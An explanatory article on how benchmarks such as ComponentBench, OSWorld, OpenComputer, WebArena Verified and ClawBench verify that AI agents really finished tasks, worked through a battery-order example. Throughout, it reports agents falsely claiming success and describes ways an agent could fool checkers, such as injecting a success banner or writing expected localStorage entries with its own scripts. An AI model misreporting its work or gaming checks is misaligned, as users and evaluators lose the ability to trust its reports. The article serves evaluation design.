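*ComponentBench* is designed to distinguish finished work from drafts and unapplied selections. Each of its 2,910 tasks centers on one interface component, such as a date picker or a table with filters. In one task, the page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and press that table's "Apply" button. The checker requires both filter values to be applied to the Invoices table with its own button and the other two tables to remain unfiltered.

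Each task also comes with a list of near misses that must not pass, which helps find checkers that accept wrong work. For the battery order, the list might include a full cart with no order placed, an order for one pack, an order for 20 packs, an order sent to the home address, and two identical orders. Running the battery checker on these cases would have exposed its errors with the 20 packs and the duplicate. A person also performed every *ComponentBench* task twice before it was included, which helps find checkers that reject correct work.

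*ComponentBench* runs its checker inside the page, so an agent that reads the page as text could look up the expected values if they were in the DOM. The benchmark instead keeps them in private variables of the page's scripts, which do not appear in the DOM, the accessibility tree or the visible text. When the component reaches the correct state, the page reveals a success banner, and the attempt counts as a success whether or not the agent reports success. An agent with a tool for running its own scripts could presumably insert the banner itself, so this protection works best when agents can only use the normal interface.

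An automatic classification of 8,864 failed attempts by five models attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation. GPT-5.4 read the records of 2,752 failures by a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and attributed 20.0% to the same cause. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and categories differ. In a further 19.9% of the first set and 15.0% of the second, an open menu, an editing mode or a selection disappeared before the agent could commit the change.

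In one failed attempt, the agent had to rearrange a column of cards to match a reference picture. It misread the picture and concluded that the column already matched. It spent all 20 of its steps insisting that the task was complete and never moved a card. This didn't affect the checker, which tested the cards and ignored the agent's messages.

In *ComponentBench*, however, "committed" refers only to the component's state in the browser, which the checker reads. An agent can therefore pass by pressing "Apply" even if no server stores the filter. A similar check of the battery shop's checkout could show that the agent submitted a correctly completed form, but the shop's orders table might still have no new row.

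## What does a check of the application's saved data prove?

A query to the shop's database shows whether the orders table has a new row, regardless of what the browser displays or the agent reports. A check based on that query can still pass a wrong order if the person who wrote it chose the wrong rows to examine or allowed changes that should have failed.

### A condition on two states

A sound check needs the application's state at the start of the attempt, s₀, and at the end, s_T. Comparing them gives the state difference, D(s₀, s_T). *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark built on copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar, divides this difference into inserted, deleted and updated rows. It uses the SQL command EXCEPT, which returns the rows of one table that are missing from another. EXCEPT compares whole rows, so an edited row appears as a deletion plus an insertion. To count it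 as an update, the benchmark matches rows by their primary key, the column that identifies each row, such as the order number.

The attempt succeeds if both parts of this condition are true:

> R(s₀, s_T) and D(s₀, s_T) ⊆ A

R is the required change, and A is the set of all changes the task permits, including R. For the battery order, R is "there is exactly one new order, and it is for two single packs of AA batteries to the office address". A also contains the bookkeeping that comes with that order, such as a lower stock count.

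Suppose that the shop keeps all order lines in one table, and that the customer already ordered the same batteries last week. Before the attempt, the table has one row:

| order_id | status | address | product | quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Complete | 12 High Street | AA-SINGLE | 2 |

After a correct attempt, it has two:

| order_id | status | address | product | quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
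| 1041 | Complete | 12 High Street | AA-SINGLE | 2 |
| 1042 | Pending | 12 High Street | AA-SINGLE | 2 |

Here are three checks, each stricter than the last. `before_lines` and `after_lines` are copies of the table from the start and end of the attempt.

```
-- Check 1: a matching order exists (pass if the count is 1 or more)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM after_lines
WHERE product = 'AA-SINGLE' AND quantity = 2
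  AND address = '12 High Street';

-- Check 2: a matching NEW order exists (add this line to check 1)
  AND order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM before_lines);

-- Check 3: the new order is the only change to the table
SELECT * FROM after_lines EXCEPT SELECT * FROM before_lines;
  -- must return one row: new number, Pending, 12 High Street, AA-SINGLE, 2
SELECT * FROM before_lines EXCEPT SELECT * FROM after_lines;
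  -- must return nothing
```

| Attempt | Rows added | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 1042: 2 AA-SINGLE, 12 High Street | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent did nothing | None | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong address | 1042: 2 AA-SINGLE, 3 Mill Lane | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Duplicate order | 1042 and 1043: each 2 AA-SINGLE, 12 High Street | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Added warranty | 1042: 2 AA-SINGLE and 1 WARRANTY, 12 High Street | Pass | Pass | Fail |

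Check 1 accepts all five attempts because last week's order satisfies it. Check 2 excludes old orders but tests only whether the expected row exists, so it misses the duplicate and the warranty. Check 3 rejects both. Its second query also catches an agent that edited or deleted an old order.

The words "exactly one" in the required change are easy to leave out. If A permits any new order with the right contents, it also permits a duplicate, and only the count in R excludes it.

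### Listing what else may change

Check 3 covers only one table. A real shop has dozens, and a correct order changes several of them. The difference in the other tables might look like this:

| Field | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AA-SINGLE | 500 | 498 | Permitted |
| Customer's last visit | 09:02 | 09:14 | Ignored |
| Shopping cart | Empty | Empty | No difference |
| Newsletter subscription | No | Yes | Not permitted, so the attempt fails |

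*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on the damage that agents do, uses a comparison of this kind. Its program drops volatile columns, such as the time of the last visit, and matches rows by primary key. It then checks every change against the task's list of permitted changes and counts anything not on the list as unauthorized. Nobody has to foresee how an agent might go wrong, because an agent that breaks something in a new way still makes a change that isn't on the list.

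If the task's author leaves out a legitimate side effect, such as the lower stock count, the check rejects every correct order. This mistake is better than permitting too much, because a single correct test order reveals it, while an overly permissive check can go unnoticed for years.

Rules about permitted changes can also contradict themselves. Suppose a task is to cancel an order, and the rule permits changes to orders whose status is "Pending". Once the agent cancels the order, its status is "Cancelled", so the rule no longer matches and the program wrongly reports damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* therefore warns against rules that depend on a column the task may change.

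A check can also compare the whole backend with a stored copy of the complete correct end state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business tasks, such as handling a return or an insurance claim. The agent can look things up in any order and recover from failed calls, because only the end state counts. Duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects show up as differences. This works best when a task has a single correct result. If the user had asked for "some AA batteries", the task author would need a separate end state for every acceptable brand and pack size.

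The comparison program can itself miss changes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tests its program by deliberately damaging each type of database before the experiment and confirming that the program detects the damage. The program compares access rights, settings and data-retention periods as well as rows. The paper never uses the agent's own report as evidence of what happened, but separately scores the report's accuracy.

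### Browser storage, company records and files

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, presents imitations of 11 well-known websites, including an Amazon-like shop called Omnizon, and 112 tasks to perform on them. The sites keep their data in localStorage, browser storage that survives reloading the page. When the agent finishes, the harness compares the stored data with its initial contents and checks the difference against a preset list of keys and values, all of which must match exactly. If the task also asks for information, such as the final cost, an AI model grades the answer, and the attempt must pass both tests. Opening `/finish` displays the current difference, and opening `/clear` restores the original data. Prices, stock and dates are fixed, so the same actions always produce the same difference.

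Garg and colleagues describe a failure that closely resembles the battery order. An agent has to buy two items on Omnizon but clicks the wrong button and adds only one to the cart. It checks out anyway and assumes it has completed the task. The stored data shows one item, so an assertion about both items fails. The check would also catch an extra item only if one of the assertions covered it.

*REAL* keeps the shop's data in the browser's localStorage instead of a database, so the check cannot reveal a disagreement between browser and server like the ones Yin and colleagues created. Garg and colleagues also let agents run their own JavaScript, and a script on a page can write to that site's localStorage, so an agent could in principle create the expected entries without using the checkout.

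*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) uses a real product, the ServiceNow platform, on which companies manage IT requests, staff records and equipment orders. Nine of the 33 tasks involve ordering items from a catalog. The checker queries the database for the order request that the agent created, so an old order cannot pass, and then verifies the items, amounts and specifications. Five more tasks involve filling in a form, and the checker compares the values in the record that the agent created with the expected ones. For tasks that involve sorting or filtering a list, the checker reads the list in the browser instead.

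Each *WorkArena* task comes with three functions that prepare the data, validate the result and clean up afterwards. A fourth function solves the task with a script, which Drouin and colleagues use to confirm that the task is possible. The script also tests the validation function, which must be wrong if it rejects the scripted solution. But the script can't show whether the validation function accepts wrong solutions.

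*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) uses 729 tasks, some adapted from WorkArena and WebArena and others new. In one run, an agent had to order an iPad Pro but had no tool for placing orders, so it opened a support ticket instead. The attempt failed because success depends on the resulting state of the platform, and the agent had not placed an order.

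Desktop programs rarely have one central database. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, run each of their 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can reset to a stored snapshot. After the attempt, a program retrieves the relevant files and settings and passes them to one or more of 134 evaluation functions. What it retrieves depends on the application:

| Application | What the checker can read |
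|---|---|
| LibreOffice (documents, spreadsheets, slides) | The saved file, compared with a reference file or tested for particular attributes |
| Thunderbird (e-mail) | Files in the user's profile folder; for an unsent message, the accessibility tree of the window |
| Chrome | Cookies, page contents and other data from the running browser |
| VS Code (programming) | Edited files, the settings file, and internal data supplied by a purpose-built extension |
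| GIMP (image editing) | The resulting image, compared with a reference image; configuration files |

If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the checker retrieves the browser's cookies and tests whether any from Amazon remain. A screenshot of the settings page would be much weaker evidence.

However, the harness may save the files itself before it retrieves them. Xie and colleagues list saving files among the steps that can follow an attempt. If the harness presses "Save", a correct file shows that the document was correct when the agent stopped, but not that the agent saved it. An agent could therefore pass the check after falsely reporting "edited and saved", and a user who relied on such a report could close the program and lose the work.

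*OSWorld* mostly tests the required change. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they found no efficient way to detect hidden side effects, and on a whole computer this is a much harder problem than in a shop's database. Programs constantly write logs, caches and temporary files, so a closed list of permitted changes would be very long. (Later audits also found errors in *OSWorld*'s checkers.)

Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites for *LOWAGENT*, including a shop with 2,565 products, and translated each into five languages. A checker tests whether particular database records exist, are absent or have the right values, and it also tests the final page. It looks for unintended changes only if the task implies that nothing else should change, as a request for two packs of batteries surely does. This keeps the work manageable, but the task's author has to recognize which tasks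 imply it.

### How OpenComputer builds its verifiers

Writing checks for one application at a time is slow. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, gave most of this work to an AI coding agent and produced 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. The agent builds a verifier for each application in four steps:

1. It lists the kinds of state that a program can inspect, such as document contents, preferences, bookmarks and metadata.
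2. It assigns each kind of state to a channel, meaning a reliable way to read it.
3. It writes small commands that read the state or test a condition, and documents them. There are about 18 commands per application.
4. It tests the commands on the running application, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and repairs those that don't work.

The channel depends on where the application keeps its data:

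| State | Typical channel |
|---|---|
| Pages and tabs in a browser | A debugging protocol, through which another program can query the running browser |
| Documents and spreadsheets | LibreOffice's programming interface, called UNO, or the saved file |
| Preferences and profile data | An SQLite database, which is a small database stored in a file |

Not every check of an application's state reads saved data. A debugging protocol queries the running browser, and UNO can read a document that is open in LibreOffice, including unsaved edits. Only the file or the profile database shows what would remain after the program closes. *OpenComputer*, like *OSWorld*, attempts a final save before checking applications where saving matters, so a correct file does not prove that the agent saved its work.

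Although the verifiers had passed their own tests, Wei and colleagues looked for errors by using them on real attempts. For each application, a strong agent performed about 15 fairly easy tasks. The verifier and an AI judge then assessed the same final state, criterion by criterion. When they disagreed and the verifier was at fault, an automatic procedure had up to three rounds to fix the verifier's code or documentation. It could not change the task or the recorded attempt.

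In a test of this procedure on 450 tasks, the verifier and the judge disagreed on 159. Wei and colleagues traced 76 of these disagreements, about one in six of all tasks, to verifier errors that ordinary software tests had missed. The procedure repaired 68 of these errors, 47 in the first round.

One of the errors involved darktable, a photo management and editing program. An agent had to import three photos, give them star ratings and attach the tag "batch_processed" to each. It did everything correctly, but the verifier marked four of the ten criteria, all about the tag, as failed. The verifier looked for tag names in the database `library.db`, but the current version of darktable keeps them in `data.db`. The query produced an error because `library.db` did not contain the table, and the verifier treated this error as proof that the tag did not exist. The repaired verifier reads both files.

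A shop's checker could make the same mistake if a software update moved the orders to another table. Reporting a failed query as "could not check" is safer than reporting it as "no order", which would make a truthful agent's claim of success look false.

To measure accuracy, Wei and colleagues had people assess 120 attempts. The final verifiers' results matched the human assessments on 113 attempts (94%), while those of an AI judge using the recorded steps and screenshots matched on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual criteria, at 97.3% against 92.2%. In one example, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighboring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The correct and incorrect entries look almost the same in a screenshot, but a program that reads the workbook finds the error at once.

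Much of this result comes from the repairs. Before them, the verifiers agreed with people on 85.2% of the same attempts, not much more often than the judge did. The rise also makes it less likely that the procedure merely taught the verifiers to copy the judge's mistakes, since copying them should not have raised agreement with people so much.

An agreement rate of 94% does not separate false positives from false negatives, so a user can't learn from it how often an accepted attempt is really a failure. The people also marked items on the same checklist, so the comparison is unlikely to reveal a requirement that the checklist omits.

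Some results are hard to express as conditions on stored data. For example, a Draw.io diagram file lists shapes and arrows, but it may not reliably show whether an arrow appears to connect the intended boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with such criteria and excluded them from the benchmark.

### Requirements that the condition omits

A state check proves only that its condition holds. In one *OpenComputer* task, the agent must arrange a piano piece for four instruments in the notation program MuseScore. The instruction specifies every note of the viola and cello parts. The published sample of checks for this task requires four parts, four measures and at least 52 notes, but none of them tests pitch, so a score full of wrong notes could pass them all.

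The instruction also specifies staccato marks on the four cello notes in the last measure and nowhere else. The sample checks require that this measure contain staccato marks and that the score contain exactly four. Four marks on the violin notes in the same measure would satisfy both. The full set may well be stricter than the sample, but the example shows how a wrong result can pass a long and precise list of checks.

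In the battery example, the check would have a similar gap if it tested the product and quantity but not the address, which is in the database and would be easy to read.

### Effects outside the database and after the check

Part of a transaction usually happens outside the application's database. When the shop accepts the battery order, it may put a confirmation e-mail in a queue for a mail server to send later. The queue entry shows that the e-mail was queued for sending, but not that it arrived. The payment provider also keeps its own records of whether the money was collected.

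Neither gap makes "order placed" false. They matter more for claims such as "I have e-mailed the invoice" or "I have paid the bill". To verify those, the checker would need the recipient's mailbox or the provider's records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares databases and adds other checks for requirements that the database cannot establish.

Comparing the two states also misses anything the agent did and then undid. If the agent switches off the account's security alerts and later switches them back on, the two snapshots are identical. A log of actions or requests would show both changes.

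A check that runs too early can wrongly pass or wrongly fail. One second after the click, it may pass an order that the shop's validation later rejects, or fail one that the shop has not yet written to the database. Waiting for the shop to finish processing solves both problems on a test site, but it does not help with changes that take effect much later, such as a shorter retention period that deletes old orders next month. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* includes such settings in its comparison and records delayed damage separately.

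### Access and resets

All these checks require read access to the application's data. *WorkArena* runs on free developer copies of the ServiceNow platform, and its code queries them through programming interfaces, according to *WorkArena++* (2024), a harder version of the benchmark. The agent should not have the same access. Monjur and colleagues use a password-like token, which only the harness has, to protect the functions that inspect and reset their databases. An agent with that token could read the database records or reset them mid-task.

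Resets matter because changes left over from one attempt can make the next one pass falsely. If an agent orders the batteries and the harness doesn't remove the order, the next agent passes check 1 before it has done anything. Monjur and colleagues restore every website's database before each attempt, and Xie and colleagues return the virtual machine to its snapshot.

The checker can leave data behind too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading function that worked out the correct end state by resetting the database and replaying a reference solution, but did not then restore the state the agent had left. A second check of a failed attempt could find the reference solution's records and pass the attempt. The paper recommends grading attempts twice as a routine test, and confirming after the session ends that the database still holds what the agent left there.

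## What can be checked when the website's database is closed?

Customers and researchers can't query a real shop's orders table. They can still collect evidence about the battery order from the messages the browser and the shop's server exchanged, and from the receipts the shop gives its customer.

### The browser's log of requests and responses

A browser can save its traffic in an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a log in the text format JSON. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the file contains the address, method and headers of each request, and the status code, headers, body and timing of each response. Browsers encrypt their connections to shops, so a harness normally records the traffic inside the browser, where it is readable.

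For the battery order, the important entries might look like this, with invented addresses:

| Request | Values sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| POST SHOP/cart/add | product=AA-SINGLE, quantity=2 | 200, with the updated cart |
| POST SHOP/checkout/place-order | cart=7731, address=12 High Street, payment=saved card | 302, redirect to SHOP/checkout/success |
| GET SHOP/checkout/success | None | 200, a page containing "Order 1042" |

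A request shows which values the browser submitted. It is better evidence than a screenshot of the completed form, because the form can change before it is submitted. But the request does not show that the server accepted those values. If the connection fails before a response arrives, the log does not show whether the server processed the request, and an agent that retries may order the batteries twice.

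The values are often spread over several requests. Here, the request that places the order contains a cart number but no product or quantity, because the server already holds the cart. A checker that reads only this request can confirm the address but not the two packs. It must also read the earlier request and make sure that nothing changed the cart in between.

A logged response proves what the server sent back. A new order number in that response is strong evidence that the shop created a record, but it isn't the record itself. The log also omits anything that doesn't involve the browser, such as a later exchange between the shop and its payment provider.

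### What the status codes mean

Each response has a three-digit status code. The definitions come from IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the technical standard for these messages.

| Code | Meaning in the standard | What it leaves open about the order |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | Whether the shop placed the order or only produced a reply |
| 302 Found, 303 See Other | The browser should continue at another address | Whether that address is the thank-you page or the payment form |
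| 202 Accepted | The server has taken the request but not finished processing it | Whether the shop will carry out the order at all |

All codes from 200 to 299 mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request, according to Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *2xx Successful*. "Accepted" here refers to the HTTP request, not to the customer's order. A shop can process a request without any technical fault and still refuse the order:

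```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "order_number": null,
  "result": "payment_failed",
  "message": "Your card was declined."
}
```

A checker that tests only for status 200 would pass this attempt. To reject it, the checker must read the response body and require an order number. Another shop might return an HTTP error code for a declined card, so the checker's author has to find out how each shop reports a refusal.

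A redirect's status code also doesn't show whether an action succeeded. A 302 response means that the requested resource is temporarily at another address, while a 303 response points the browser to another page as an indirect answer to its request. The shop might use a 302 response to send one customer to the thank-you page and another back to the payment form. Only the destination, given in the response's "Location" header, distinguishes the two.

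Of the three codes, 202 confirms the least. nodejs.cn's *202 Accepted*, a copy of MDN's page, explains that the server may not have started processing the request and may still refuse it when it does. HTTP provides no way to send the outcome later, so the browser has to make another request to get it. This code would suit the shops described earlier that first record an order as "Received" and validate it afterwards. An agent that gets a 202 response can truthfully report that it submitted the order, but it should check the order's page before reporting more.

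### WebArena Verified checks the requests

*WebArena Verified*, the revised version of the WebArena benchmark, uses network traffic as evidence. Its documentation gives two main reasons for preferring traffic to page elements. A new page layout does not affect the check, and researchers can regrade an old recording without running a browser.

The program reduces the traffic to a list of events and looks for the ones that the task requires. A check for the battery order could look like this, adapted from ServiceNow's examples:

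```
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "last_event_only": false,
  "expected": {
    "url": "__SHOPPING__/checkout/place-order",
    "http_method": "POST",
    "headers": {"referer": "__SHOPPING__/checkout"},
    "post_data": {"address": "12 High Street"},
    "response_status": 302
  }
}
```

The "referer" header contains the address of the page from which the browser sent the request. Since "last_event_only" is false, any matching event in the recording is enough, so the agent can visit other pages after ordering without failing the check. A task can have several such checks, and this task would need another for the product and quantity. The program can also ignore parts of an address that change on every visit, such as a session number, and compare dates by value. This avoids many of the false rejections caused by comparing whole addresses as text.

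Some of the gaps in page checks remain. Two identical orders pass because the first match is enough. An order with an unrequested item also passes, unless another check covers it, because the configuration lists only events that must occur.

A more serious gap is that the event records described in ServiceNow's documentation keep only the status code of the server's response, although the HAR file also contains the body. If a shop's server returns status 200 whether or not the payment succeeds, this check cannot distinguish a successful order from a declined card. Requiring a later visit to the thank-you page would help at shops that show this page only after a successful order.

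Checks on requests also favor agents that use the website's forms. Chow and colleagues' program-writing agent completed 77.8% of the 581 *WebArena Verified* tasks they considered valid, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only the browser. A program like theirs could place a correct order through an address meant for other software, but a check that expects the form's address would reject it.

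### An explicit status in the agent's answer

*WebArena Verified* also changes how agents report. Instead of closing with free text, the agent fills in four fields. For a successful battery order, the answer would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "action": "mutate",
  "status": "SUCCESS",
  "results": null,
  "error_details": null
}
```

The benchmark uses "mutate" for tasks that change something, rather than find information or open a page. According to ServiceNow, every task has exactly one check of the agent's answer and may have any number of traffic checks. An attempt scores 1 only if every check passes.

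This format makes false claims of success easy to count. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* shows a failed attempt in which the answer check passed but the traffic check found no matching event. If the expected status was "SUCCESS", the agent claimed a success that the recording does not support. A program can find such claims by comparing two fields, without searching for keywords or phrases. The explicit statuses also replace WebArena's "N/A" for impossible tasks, so an agent has to state what went wrong.

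As in most benchmarks, an agent that honestly reports failing a feasible task scores 0, the same as one that falsely claims success. The result file keeps the checks separate, so researchers can still count each case.

The file also labels errors in checking, such as a missing recording or an answer that the program can't parse, separately from failed checks. Both count as 0, so an agent that orders the right batteries but leaves out a quotation mark in its answer fails the task. But the separate label lets a researcher find these attempts, which would otherwise look like missing orders.

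### Backend state or network events?

*WebArena Verified* claims in its abstract to "verify backend state for state-changing tasks", but its documentation describes a public program that checks the agent's answer and network events instead. ServiceNow describes the network check as the only one in the open-source version that inspects recordings.

A score from the public program measures submitted requests. The documented check confirms that the browser sent the right values and the server answered with the expected code, but not that the right record ended up in the shop's database, as the abstract implies if read literally. The abstract may refer to another version of the program, or use "backend state" loosely for anything beyond the visible page.

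On WebArena's own shop, the difference should rarely matter. Its software doesn't change, so a researcher can confirm once that a given request and status code coincide with a new row in the orders table. But the difference would matter with the forged responses that Yin and colleagues used, because a recording made in the browser would contain them and the check could pass an order that the shop never saved.

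ServiceNow says the check cannot verify the page's appearance, the text on it, the state of its scripts, content that loads after the page first appears, or the user's experience of the site. This list of limitations leaves out whether the database has a record, which matters much more for an order than most of the items listed.

### ClawBench stops the order before it arrives

A benchmark on live websites has a different problem, because a successful shopping test would place a real order. *ClawBench* (2026) avoids this by blocking the last step. Its original version has 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking a dog walker and writing product reviews, on 144 live websites. For each task, people identified the final request that would have an irreversible effect. When the browser is about to send a matching request, an interceptor blocks it, saves a copy and ends the attempt.

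The harness records five layers of evidence:

- a video of the whole session
- a screenshot for each action
- a log of clicks, typing and other browser actions
- the HTTP requests, with their headers and bodies
- the agent's messages, including its reasoning and tool calls

An AI judge then compares the recording with that of a person who did the same task, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

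Because the request never reaches the shop, the server never accepts or refuses the order. The batteries could be out of stock, the shop might not deliver to the office, or the login might have expired at the last moment, and the agent would still pass. A pass can show that the agent was about to submit the right order, but not whether it would have noticed a refusal. Many false reports of success begin with a refusal that the agent missed.

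For most purchases, the original version doesn't capture the order request. ClawBench's package page explains that the agent has no valid credit card, so these tasks use a URL pattern that can never match. The task list on Hugging Face shows such patterns for orders on Uber Eats and Instacart, tickets from Ticketmaster and a drill from Home Depot. The package page contradicts itself in its example, an order for one Pad Thai, where it describes the interceptor catching the final request but prints a pattern that matches nothing. The judge must decide from the rest of the recording whether the agent reached the last step with one Pad Thai, the home address and the note "no peanuts".

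These tasks had a large effect on the results. The interceptor captured a final request in 111 of the 1,224 attempts by eight models, while the judge passed about 215. So at least 100 of the passes, nearly half, had no captured final request.

### Telling the final request from the others

Live websites generate so many requests that the one completing a task is hard to pick out. *ClawBench* classified 177,687 requests that used a method for sending or changing data but were not a task's final step. Advertising and tracking accounted for 57.1%, and another 41.5% were security challenges or requests that only read data. Only 464 contained a word such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and *ClawBench* found that none of those committed an irreversible change. A checker that accepted any POST request with "checkout" in its address would therefore accept many attempts in which nobody ordered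 anything.

Even a pattern written for one task can match too early. In one attempt, an agent told to buy two skin care products was still typing the delivery address when the run ended. The shop's checkout page had already sent a preliminary request with an empty address, city and phone number, and this request matched the pattern. The judge correctly failed the attempt because the agent never submitted the order.

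The patterns on Hugging Face suggest that this could happen elsewhere. The pattern for a review on the software site G2 matches an address containing "autosave_answers", and the one for Capterra matches "partial-review". These names suggest that the websites may send such requests while the user is still writing. Since a match ends the attempt, an agent could be stopped before it submits the review.

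Patterns can also be too broad. The pattern for an e-mail task requires the action "send" but not the right recipient or subject, so the judge has to check those.

### How far to trust ClawBench's judge

People agreed with the judge on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The researchers compared these rates partly because the judge is from the same model family as Sonnet 4.6 and could have favored Sonnet 4.6 for that reason.

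The lower agreement figure is worse than it looks, because GPT-5.4 failed nearly all its tasks and a judge could reach high agreement by rejecting everything. The percentages correspond to 10 disagreements for Sonnet 4.6 and 23 for GPT-5.4, out of 153 attempts each. Since the judge passed only 10 of GPT-5.4's attempts, it must have rejected at least 13 that people would have passed. Under the human verdicts, GPT-5.4's success rate would be between 8.5% and 22%, instead of the published 6.5%.

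The judge's rules also allow an agent to pass without completing the task. An agent can pass if it did everything correctly until the website required phone verification, or if it tried to pay with the fake card and failed. This is fair to the agents, which can't do better under the circumstances, but it means that in some passing attempts a report of "order placed" would be false.

### The newer version and its scores

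The second version of *ClawBench* has 130 tasks on 63 platforms and checks each result in two stages, according to its leaderboard. A program first tests whether the agent's final request matches the task's pattern. If it does, an AI judge reads the contents of the captured request and decides whether they fulfill the instruction. An agent that enters the wrong delivery address can pass the first stage but should fail the second.

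These are the four best results that *ClawBench* listed in May 2026, all with the same harness, called Hermes:

| Model | Request matched | Contents accepted (lenient) | Contents accepted (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The lenient judge accepts a request if nothing in it contradicts the instruction, while the strict judge rejects it if anything is ambiguous. For Claude Opus 4.7, the verdict depends on which judge is used in 26 of the 71 attempts with a matching request. Many of these requests may lack the information needed to judge them. For example, the final request in the battery order contains a cart number but not the number of packs in the cart, so the lenient judge would accept it and the strict judge would reject it. The harness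 has already recorded the earlier requests, and reading them would resolve some of these cases.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also the judge, so it graded its own attempts. Its low score under the strict rules gives no sign of favoritism, but having a second judge grade the same attempts would test this directly.

Scores on the original tasks have also risen, because of changes to harnesses and instructions as well as better models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of them with the harness used in the paper and 56.9% with Hermes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.4%. In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6 written instructions derived from recordings of people using websites, and its success rate on 152 of the tasks rose from 32.9% to 68.4%.

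Part of those instructions describes what evidence should be on the page when a task is complete. Jiang and colleagues credit the instructions with helping agents recognize completion. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test this part separately from the navigation advice. Because *ClawBench* blocks the final request in many tasks, the agents often had no real confirmation to recognize.

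### Receipts that a customer can check

A user who asks an agent to order batteries usually has neither a HAR file nor an interceptor. Most browsers can export a HAR file, but it may contain passwords and the cookies that keep the user logged in, so sending it to someone else to check is risky. An ordinary receipt is easier to read and, for a single order, is often better evidence.

| Receipt | What it supports | What it leaves open |
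|---|---|---|
| Order number in the agent's message | Something the user can look up | Whether the number exists, and what the order contains |
| Order history, opened by the user | The shop has a record with these items and this address | Whether the shop will accept payment and deliver |
| Confirmation e-mail | The shop's system processed the order far enough to send a message | Whether the shop has accepted the order or only received it |
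| Notification from the bank | The shop requested this amount | Which items it was for, and whether the shop will collect the money |

A user can check an order number in the agent's message by searching for it in the order history. The number alone doesn't prove that the order exists, since a model can misread or invent one.

The order history is usually the most informative of these receipts. It is best to open it on another device or in a new session. It normally shows the items, quantity, address and status, and a duplicate order appears as a second entry. It won't show other changes, such as a newsletter subscription or a new default address, and a customer who ordered without an account may not have an order history.

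That customer has to rely mainly on the confirmation e-mail, which has the advantage of coming through a separate channel. The agent can't produce a genuine e-mail from the shop by changing the page in its browser, although an agent with access to the mailbox could misreport what the e-mail says. The customer should read the e-mail directly and check the quantity and address, because a confirmation for 20 packs looks much like one for two.

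A missing confirmation e-mail is much weaker evidence that an order failed than a received one is that it succeeded. The shop may send it late, a spam filter may catch it, or the agent may have mistyped the address. Ordering again because no e-mail has come may duplicate the purchase, so it is safer to check the order history first or, without an account, to ask the shop.

A confirmation e-mail may not mean that the shop has accepted the order. Under the Amazon conditions quoted earlier, it acknowledges only the customer's offer to buy. A bank notification may not mean that the customer has paid, because shops often reserve an amount when the customer orders and collect it when they ship. If the shop cancels the order, the bank may release the reserved money.

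Developers could also give these receipts to a verifier. *ClawBench* already creates a new mailbox for every attempt so that agents can register on websites and receive verification codes. If a test shop processed orders and sent real confirmations, the harness could read the confirmation in that mailbox and compare it with the user's instruction, without needing access to the shop's database or relying on the agent's account of what arrived.

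## What can a screenshot prove?

Screenshots are the easiest evidence to collect about an agent's work. They require no access to the shop's database, network traffic or e-mail, and the harness already takes one at nearly every step. But a screenshot records only what the screen displayed at one moment. For the battery order, it can prove that a page with an order number, two packs and the office address appeared, but not that the shop kept the order, that there is only one, or that nothing else changed.

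### When the screen is the result

A screenshot is often better evidence than a stored file when a user wants something to look a certain way, such as a desktop in dark mode or a slide with a centered title. This is the case for the diagram tasks that Wei and colleagues excluded from *OpenComputer*.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Are We Done Yet?*, built a judge that receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. Their set of 1,260 tasks for Apple's desktop programs suits this approach because many have visible results, such as an open calendar, and the set avoids tasks that need private data or an account. Even so, the judge was right at most 73% of the time with models from 2024.

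A judge also needs the right screenshot. In a case study in *VeriCUA*, an agent was supposed to center some text and export the result. The export finished, and every judge in the comparison passed the attempt. Sun and colleagues' verifier searched the recording and found a preview frame that showed the text at the top. The judges had received at most eight frames each, so they may not have received the preview. A program that checked only whether the exported file existed would have made the same mistake.

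### Six sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | A screen from the battery order | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The picture precedes the action's effect | A completed checkout form with a "Place order" button | A later picture |
| The decisive part is out of view | A confirmation with the delivery address further down, or behind a cookie notice | A better picture, after scrolling or closing the notice |
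| The judge misreads the text | "Qty: 20", read as "Qty: 2" | An enlarged picture, or the page's text |
| Saved and unsaved work look the same | A new address typed into the account page | A picture of the page after reopening it, or the stored record |
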